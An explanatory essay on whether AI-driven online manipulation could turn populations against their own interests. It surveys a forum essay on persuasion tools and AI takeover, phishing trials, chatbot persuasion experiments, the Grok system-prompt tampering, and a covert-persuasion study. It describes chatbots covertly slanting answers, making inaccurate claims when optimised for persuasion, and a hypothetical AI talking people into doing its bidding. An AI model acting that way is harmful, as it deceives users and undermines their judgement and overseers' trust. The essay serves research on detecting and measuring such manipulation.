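# Can Online Manipulation Turn Humanity Against Its Own Interests, and How Would Anyone Detect It?

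## The claim and the steps it depends on

Online manipulation is the use of websites, social media, messages and chatbots to change what people believe or do by deceiving them or getting around their judgement. The manipulator may be a stranger who poses as a bank to deceive one person at a time, or a government that runs thousands of fake accounts to try to influence a whole country. Researchers have mostly studied such cases separately, but some people who work on AI safety see them as part of a larger threat. Most people now get much of their information through software. If software also learns to persuade better than people do, whoever controls it, or conceivably the software itself, might steer whole populations slowly and without open conflict.

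The claim has a strong form and a weak form, and it is easy to use evidence for the weak form to argue for the strong one. The strong form is that manipulation can lead humanity to destroy or disempower itself. The weak form is that manipulation makes societies worse at working out what is true and deciding what to do about it, which raises the odds of other disasters. The strong form requires large effects on many people, all in roughly the same direction. The weak form is more plausible because it requires only confusion, but it is also harder to test, since almost any bad public decision will seem to confirm it.

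### Where the idea comes from

Both forms appear in an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo published as *Persuasion Tools* (2020) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Its subtitle asked whether there could be an "AI takeover without AGI or agency", AGI being artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of *Persuasion Tools*, from the research group where he did part of the work, opens with two remarks by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on the same forum. In one, Dai imagines a system that takes any conclusion and any target audience and returns the arguments most likely to convince that audience. After that, he thought, nobody could join a discussion without risking having their values "hijacked". The other remark is an item from his list of unusual AI disasters: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans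 effectively insane." ("Memetic" refers to ideas spreading from person to person, somewhat as genes spread.)

Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation, and his own forecast was less extreme. He expected progress in persuasion to be "gradual and slow" and defences to improve too. The net result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that societies would get somewhat worse at telling true from false. He did not rule out something more extreme, but his main argument was that even a modest decline matters, because it would make AI problems harder to notice and solve and would raise the risk of war, revolution and terrorism. He gave a 5% chance that the subject was more important than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

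He argues that the tools might gain on the defences largely because of better feedback. Past propagandists sent out a message and waited for slow, noisy signs of whether it had worked. A chatbot with millions of users gets feedback from every conversation, and language models make it easy to measure something as vague as a person's ideology and then train a system to change it. Small gains might also compound. Kokotajlo mentions a campaign whose ideas replicate 10% better than before. If that advantage held through ten rounds of sharing, the ideas would be about 2.6 times as common as they would otherwise have been. In practice, the compounding stops at some point because audiences run out and rivals copy the technique.

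In the discussion that followed, he called the "AI takeover" part of the title a mistake. He thought he might have had in mind a world where AI tools entrench an ideology, and AI systems boss people around even though none of them plans anything. He also described the strong form at its purest, in which a very persuasive AI talks people into doing its bidding. The soldiers, engineers and financiers are all human, and from outside it looks like one group of people conquering the rest. In the version he found realistic, people use persuasion tools on themselves and their own side to become more faithful to what they already believe.

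One reader objected that persuasion favours ideas people find attractive. Kokotajlo accepted the objection, which seems to me quite damaging to the more sweeping versions of the story. Anyone trying to convince the world to maximise its number of paperclips (the stock example of a pointless machine goal) would have to compete with religions, nations and causes that people already care about, and would probably lose. A manipulator with an arbitrary goal therefore does better to hide it, or to push people further in a direction they are already going.

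### What counts as manipulation

People sometimes say that AI could "socially engineer" humanity. In computer security, *social engineering* has the much narrower meaning of deceiving a person into doing something, such as handing over a password or money. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes winning someone's trust to commit fraud. The victim need not change any lasting opinion and only has to believe briefly that, for example, a caller is from the bank.

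*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information. *Manipulation* is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the observation that manipulation gets a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so the difference must lie in the method. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys philosophers' disagreement about which methods count. Some say manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising, but a looser reading would include dressing up for a job interview. Others say manipulation is trickery, which plants a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. This describes Iago's treatment of Othello well, but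 it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, where the target can see what is happening. A third group therefore counts pressure short of coercion as manipulation.

For online influence, it makes sense to combine the first two ideas and define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Open pressure then needs separate treatment, which matters for movements because their members pressure each other openly. The definition also allows for manipulation through true statements. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Both figures are accurate, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to consent when they hear the first. A feed or chatbot can do something similar on every topic it covers by choosing which accurate facts to show, and a fact-checker would find nothing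 to correct.

Manipulation can also benefit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man who manipulates a friend into sticking with her own decision to leave an abusive partner. Honest persuasion can also do harm when the persuader is wrong. So evidence that someone was manipulating people is not enough to show that those people ended up worse off.

### Judging what is against someone's interests

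Outsiders often accuse a group of acting against its own interests when the group wants something the outsiders do not. A low-paid worker might vote for a party that will cut her benefits because a forged leaflet led her to believe the party would raise them. She might also know about the cut and vote for the party anyway because she cares more about schools or religion. Her vote is a mistake by her own standards only in the first case.

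Outsiders have long tried to define other people's interests. Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* describes how critics of ideology separate people's "real" interests from the "apparent" ones that fit a bad social order. The distinction is useful because a social order can shape what people want. But it gives a great deal of authority to whoever defines the real interests, and a manipulator could claim that authority. A safer definition is that an action is against a person's interests when it damages what that person values, judged by their own aims and accurate information.

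This is close to a standard from the debate over "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to help people choose better. The standard is that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) admits in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the phrase is ambiguous. It is clearest when people already had a settled preference and the nudge helped them satisfy it. Self-control problems form a second category. The standard is harder to apply when people would be content with several different outcomes, or when the nudge itself creates the preference they use to judge it.

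In practice there are three ways to apply the standard, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The natural starting point is the person's *own stated aims*. Someone who wants a secure retirement and sends their savings to a fraudster has acted against their own aim, and we don't need an outsider's values to say so. But aims conflict, and they change with the moment. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, discusses an experiment in which people picked a snack in advance and then, a week later, got an unexpected chance to choose again. Between 62% and 82% of those who had picked the healthy snack switched to the unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were at each point. It isn't obvious which choice showed what they really wanted. Ferreira proposes deferring only to choices that people, at the time of the evaluation, would want themselves to repeat.

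*Later regret* has the advantage of letting people judge for themselves, often with better information. But people also regret reasonable bets that happened to lose. Worse, successful influence can remove the regret, so the test is weakest where manipulation has worked best. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sunstein's point that a nudge may change an earlier preference, leaving people happy with, and possibly grateful for, something they did not want beforehand. Similarly, a committed member of a destructive movement may report no regret.

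*Measurable harm*, such as illness or lost money, can be counted without asking people how they feel. But people knowingly give up money and health for things they value more, as strikers and mountaineers do. Measurable harm also leaves out losses that nobody assigns a monetary value, such as the loss of influence over one's own government. That loss is part of *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step decline of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

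The most convincing evidence combines the tests by pairing a record of what people wanted before anyone tried to influence them with later measurements showing that they ended up worse off by that standard. Fraud cases often provide such evidence, but votes and opinions seldom do. For these, it is usually wiser to ask whether someone deceived people than whether people chose wrongly.

### The steps from one person to a population

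For the strong claim to come true, several things have to happen.

1. The manipulation reaches people. A message that nobody opens does nothing, however well a machine has written it.
2. Beliefs change, or at least one belief that matters for a decision.
3. Behaviour changes. People hold many opinions that they never act on.
4. Many people act together, or separately in ways that add up, as when thousands of households each refuse a vaccine.
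5. The effect lasts long enough to do damage, or someone keeps renewing it.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

The steps do not always happen in this order. A fraud victim can go straight from a brief false belief to a bank transfer, and people in a movement may act first, to keep their friends, and come to believe later. The steps are also not independent, because a system that is very good at changing beliefs may also be good at keeping them changed. Still, evidence for one step is often presented as if it were evidence for all six. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's survey answers provides evidence about the second step but little about the third or fourth.

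The last step drew the sharpest disagreement among the forum's writers. One optimistic argument is that an attacker must be able to predict that a message will mislead its reader, so a defender with equally good AI can predict this too, and can warn the reader or block the message. The reply is that this works for a false claim about a bank account, but not for a long, friendly conversation about what is right or worth wanting, where neither the reader nor the defending AI can reliably tell a correct argument from a merely persuasive one. The defender may also be unable to see the other messages the attacker considered and rejected.

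The steps that concern belief can be put into a rough formula:

> population shift = share reached × average shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts

Because the terms multiply, a small value for any one of them keeps the result small. A weak argument built into a service that half the country uses might shift the country's opinion more than a brilliant one that reaches one person in a thousand. The formula leaves out people passing a message on to their friends, which would raise the total, and rival campaigns, which would lower it. An average can also hide very large changes in a few people. The result is only a shift in opinion, and some of the people whose opinions shift won't act on them, though a movement may need only a small number who do.

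### How to read the size of an effect

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 residents of a town that is about to vote on a new reservoir. They toss a coin for each resident, and 1,000 get messages arguing against the reservoir while the other 1,000 get none. This *random assignment* makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups' opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the messages are the likely cause.

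A week later everyone rates the reservoir from 0 to 100. The group without messages averages 60 and the group with messages averages 57, a gap of 3 points. Whether that gap is large depends on how much people's ratings vary anyway, which the *standard deviation* (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 and the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within 20 points of the average. With that SD, the effect is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 SD. Effects expressed in SDs can be roughly compared between studies that used different scales. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.8 points.

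The researchers also ask how people intend to vote. In the group without messages, 69% say yes, compared with 64% in the other group. That is a fall of 5 *percentage points*, though a headline could equally call it a fall of 7 percent, since 5 is about 7% of 69. Persuasion studies often use "percentage points" both for this change in the share of people who intend to vote yes and for the average change in everyone's rating, which was 3 points on the rating scale.

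Now suppose that only half of the people sent messages ever opened them. The gap of 3 points is the *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of sending the messages on everyone assigned to get them, including people who never opened them. If unopened messages did nothing, the people who opened them must have moved by 6 points on average, because half of 6 is 3. Comparing openers with non-openers would not reliably give that figure, since people who open political messages differ from people who ignore them, and the coin toss didn't decide who opened them. If the researchers return three months later and find a gap of 1 point, a third of the shift has lasted.

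## How fraud and open persuasion work on one person

Fraud requires less of a manipulator than persuasion does, because the victim's false belief only has to last until they act. In a typical attack, the attacker chooses a target, who may be one accountant or everyone in a staff directory, and impersonates someone the target trusts or obeys, such as a bank, a boss or the IT department. The attacker then gives the target a reason to hurry, because a person who waits may check whether the request is real, and asks for one action, such as opening a link or sending a payment. The usual form online is *phishing*, in which a message impersonates a trusted sender. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to the recipient.

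People reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to FBI figures in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. Phishing and similar impersonation drew the most complaints, 191,561, but investment fraud was the main source of fraud losses, as HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported. People over 60 lost about $7.7 billion.

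The FBI also gave AI its own section for the first time, counting 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of about $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses, and probably an undercount, since victims often can't tell whether software wrote a message. The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, compared with about $39,000 for online fraud in general. The two categories may contain different mixes of crimes, but the comparison provides no evidence that AI makes each fraud much more damaging. AI may matter more by making fraud cheaper to attempt.

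These complaints describe people who ended up worse off by their own standards, which is the kind of evidence required to support the claim about humanity's interests. Experiments usually measure milder effects. Many record only a changed survey answer, while some record whether a person gives up money, effort or their name. Actions that harm the person are a separate outcome and much harder to study.

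### Trials of AI-written phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link in the message. The rate was 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI messages and 56% when a human helped the AI. Because each group had only about 25 people, the true rate for the automated messages could plausibly be between about 35% and 73%. The trial is good evidence that tailored AI messages get more clicks than the control messages, but its evidence that AI is as effective as a human expert is weak.

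In a much larger trial, a human expert outperformed AI at personalising phishing emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a human or an AI wrote them, and 10% clicked on emails personalised by AI. A senior researcher with experience of phishing also personalised 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24% of recipients clicked on those.

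But the 100 handmade emails took nearly 12 hours and produced 24 clicks, while the automated ones cost about 3 cents each and produced 330. A criminal who wants one particular executive would still do better with the expert, but one who needs any employee at all would choose the automated emails. The AI models were fairly modest and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so newer models may have closed some of the gap.

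The university let the trial's emails past its spam filter, which raised the click rates, but it had also sent everyone training material a week before the emails began, which probably lowered them. The trial measured only clicks. Clicking led to a page explaining the exercise, and nobody lost a password or any money. In a real attack, some people who click would stop before taking the next step towards harm.

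### Filters and training

Filters have trouble catching messages like these because a good phishing email reads like ordinary mail. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. The request is often more suspicious than the wording. Confirming it through another channel, or setting up accounts so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in, is therefore safer than relying on people to recognise a fake by reading it.

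The evidence on training is mixed. Two exercises at the same university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, while a similar handwritten template in the later trial had a rate of 4.1%. Training may have caused the fall, but Czybik and colleagues note that staff holidays and inactive accounts could also explain it. Even if staff had learned to spot templates, the personalised AI emails still had a click rate of 10%.

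*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Ten days after training, participants received a simulated phishing email requesting their login details. People who had learned mindfulness techniques (roughly, pausing to pay attention before acting) did better than people who had learned more rules or had no training, but ten days is a short test of a habit. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long exercise with more than 13,000 simulated emails, starting with a baseline round before any training. No employee saw the same email twice, which stops people from recognising an old test. It also makes progress harder to measure, because failure rates can fall when a month's email happens to be less tempting.

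### Persuasion in plain sight

A fraud usually fails once the victim checks it, whereas open persuasion has to work on someone who knows what the persuader wants and can argue back. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how well AI does this. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had set on one of 707 political issues. The study measured persuasion only through survey answers. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

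Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more.

The researchers then varied four things that might make a model more persuasive.

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
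- **Post-training**, meaning any further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. Training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The method that worked used a second model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one most likely to change the person's mind. Training a model to imitate thousands of successful conversations made no detectable difference.
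- **Prompting**, meaning the instructions a model gets before the conversation. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

The scoring method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, so the safeguards a company builds into its own models can't stop other people from using the technique.

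The small effect of personalisation is surprising next to the phishing results, where it more than doubled the click rate. Personal details may matter more in a phishing email because they help make a false identity believable. An argument about tax policy doesn't depend on a false identity, and the points that persuade one reader seem to persuade most others too.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of methods, which the researchers estimated would move people 15.9 points, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the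 researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy dropped and it became no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls when models give more facts because they run out of true ones they can recall.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Views about well-known candidates are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, in late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100 and then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. People who talked to a chatbot for the other side moved about 2 to 4 points towards its candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots that agreed with people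 had little effect.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, points out that the shift reached double digits in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. Voters presumably knew less about the measure than about Trump, so a chatbot had more to tell them. These results are again survey answers. A 3-point change in how warmly people rate a candidate will change few votes except among those already close to undecided.

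Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on a real election is unclear, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people would be easier to persuade if they didn't know. Telling people that a message comes from an AI doesn't seem to weaken its effect much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, almost everyone who saw an AI label believed it, yet the messages changed their views about as much as those of people who saw a human label.

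*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with video advertisements, which campaigns already use. It tested seven models on 19,145 people in two survey experiments. On whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for cheaper in-state tuition at state colleges, chatbots raised the share of people in favour by about 20 percentage points and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted 13.6% of people and an advertisement shifted 5.9%, but the researchers adapted the advertisement figure from an earlier study because a fault had left their own video blank.

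Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Participants answered immediately after the conversation or video. The comparison also favours chatbots because, outside a survey, a campaign can show a 30-second video to someone who is waiting for a different one to start, but a chatbot needs that person to write back several times.

### Why experts lost to AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test than beating an advertisement. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of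 up to £1,000.

Ordinary people moved their partners' survey answers by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3. AI moved answers by about 13. The researchers then let 43 debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each stage of their old conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. To remove this advantage, the researchers made some of the AI models write replies of human length at human speed. Under those limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

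Because the researchers assigned people to the normal or restricted AI at random, the restriction almost certainly caused the fall, but it is less clear which part of the restriction was responsible. The restricted AI was slower and briefer, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Several results suggest that the number of such claims, which the researchers' earlier work calls *information density*, matters most. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. In the 2025 experiments,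 too, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The number of claims doesn't explain every result. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report after coaching, the coached debaters seem to have made only 4 or 5 claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive or they did something else that helped. Chen, Kalla and Le reused the instruction to concentrate on information and found no overall gain. It helped Claude and Grok but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. In their conversations, bigger shifts were strongly associated with suggesting something concrete to do, but not clearly associated with citing sources and numbers. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked, which would explain why the instruction didn't help overall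 but not why it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. The number of claims probably explains much of why AI beat people typing by hand, but adding more facts doesn't seem to be a reliable way to make any given model more persuasive.

The experiments also don't show why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims on it. This last possibility would be the most worrying, because the length of an argument would then get around people's judgement even when everyone knows its purpose.

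Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Software did better in the 2025 study, where automated accuracy ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A company that runs a chatbot could therefore use software to check far more of the chatbot's claims than a human team could. Outsiders would find this much harder because the conversations are private.

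### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

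The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship, but a second experiment found a similar pattern. Of the strategies it tested, giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most and raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A combination of several strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

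Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A supporter of nuclear disarmament who signs a petition for it after a chatbot encourages her is acting on a view she already held. The large effects on signing are therefore weaker evidence that AI can turn people against their own aims, though they do show how a movement might use AI to get its existing supporters to do more.

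At the end of the contest with the canvassers, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Giving to charity costs money, but there is no reason to think it harmed the givers, and such small sums are weak evidence about who would hand over their savings.

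Both sets of experiments also paid people to take part. In ordinary life, most people would probably ignore an unexpected message from a stranger's chatbot.

### How much lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third remained in the voter experiments. Conversations with AI have also weakened belief in conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted two months.

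Much less of the effect remains after longer gaps. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with AI or human experts. On policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months for both human and AI persuaders.

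If a tenth of a country's adults had one such conversation, the country's average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain ten months later. A single burst of persuasion just before a vote could matter, but a lasting change would need much wider reach or repetition. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people get tired of them and stop listening.

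### Why harm is hard to test

No ethics board would let researchers try to talk people out of their savings, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, used small stakes. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with an AI that was secretly trying to steer them, while others read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could commit part of a small bonus to their choice.

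The investment task was the only one in which the AI made people more willing to commit money. The funds were fictional, and the AI argued for the safer one in some conversations and the riskier one in others, so this result shows that the AI influenced people, not that it harmed them. In the policy task, the researchers told some versions of the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% when the AI was given only a goal. The extra manipulation made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds.

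*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came a little closer to measuring regret. Of the people who used a chatbot, 61.2% chose a book that the researchers had secretly labelled as sponsored, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. Each person could then keep the book or take $1. When the researchers revealed the steering and offered the choice again, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most people who had chosen to keep it still did, either because the book suited them well enough or because the persuasion had shaped the preference they used to judge it.

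A bank could study serious harm without causing any by giving a new fraud warning to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' losses over the next year. This would measure real victims' losses, but it would show how much damage the warning prevents rather than how much an AI can do.

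## Hidden persuasion by a widely used chatbot and how audits would reveal it

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot that argues openly. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay anyone, because people already ask the chatbot for recipes, tax advice and news. The company could try *covert persuasion*, which is persuasion hidden in a conversation about something else.

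### How a provider could slant a chatbot

The easiest way to make a chatbot covertly persuasive is to edit its *system prompt*, the instructions it gets before every conversation, which users usually don't see. The edit takes minutes and affects all users at once.

A company could also make a chatbot partisan through training, which would leave no hidden instruction for anyone to find. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards its model for answers that fit chosen traits, such as discussing politics in a way that reveals neither a conservative nor a liberal leaning. The same procedure could reward a partisan trait instead.

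A provider could also control which sources the chatbot uses. When the chatbot searches the web, it can phrase its searches to return mostly one side's evidence, and then summarise that evidence accurately.

A chatbot can slant its answers without making a false statement. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to only one side's arguments, or examine one side's ideas more critically than the other's. Each answer is defensible on its own, and the slant appears only when someone compares many of them.

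The best-known documented case was much clumsier. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that it did so when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

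People noticed because the topic turned up where it didn't belong. Other changes to Grok were less conspicuous. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier edit that briefly stopped Grok from saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok's instructions were to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That month, when a user asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it looked through Musk's posts before answering, according to another AFP report on SpaceDaily. All three cases involve a slant in the choice of sources, which someone who saw only the finished answer might not suspect.

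### Eight weeks of covert argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot service to test what a careful attempt at hidden persuasion could achieve, as reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning trips, and they could import their preferences from the AI they already used.

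In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group (1,422 people) used a version of the chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified version. At the end, one of those two groups (632 people) had a single overtly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

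The covert version had instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was to leave UBI out.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
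| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about UBI, in conversations that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the true effects that would fit the data. The 1-point estimate cannot be distinguished from zero, since the data would also fit a small movement in the opposite direction. The interval for the 0.034 SD estimate just touches zero, and the estimate counts as statistically significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

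The result is still compatible with a shift of 3 points, enough to decide many close elections. The initial effect was so small that the researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

### Why low reach is only part of the explanation

The chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered UBI.

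The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages in all the people the persuasion never reached. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing that side.) If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, the effect on them was:

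> 0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The confidence interval for this figure runs from 0 to 0.14 SD. If low reach had been the only problem, the people reached should have moved about as much as those who had the overt conversation, 0.36 SD. The average for the whole group would then have been about 0.18 SD (0.36 × 0.51), five times what the researchers found. Low reach therefore explains only a rough halving of the effect, and something else must account for the remaining fivefold reduction.

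The covert arguments were much shorter, which probably explains some of the gap between the covert and overt effects. Timing may explain more. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while a covert remark might have been several weeks old by the final survey. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD among people who'd had an opening for UBI within a day of that survey, but 0.09 SD when the researchers counted openings from the whole previous week. These groups weren't randomly assigned and depended on how people used the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the earlier finding that about 40% of an overt conversation's effect remains after a month, which would reduce 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD.

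Repeating the persuasion didn't obviously make it more effective. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for it had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Both numbers are small, so this is a weak test of what a daily reminder would do.

### Whether effective persuasion gives itself away

The researchers suggest that a provider would struggle to make covert persuasion both effective and hard to notice by changing only the chatbot's instructions, because a chatbot that raises politics more often or argues harder is more likely to arouse suspicion. Consistent with this, the overt conversation in their study was about ten times as persuasive as the covert treatment and about twelve times as noticeable. Even the more restrained covert treatment made people 0.12 SD more likely to call the chatbot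 biased and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it.

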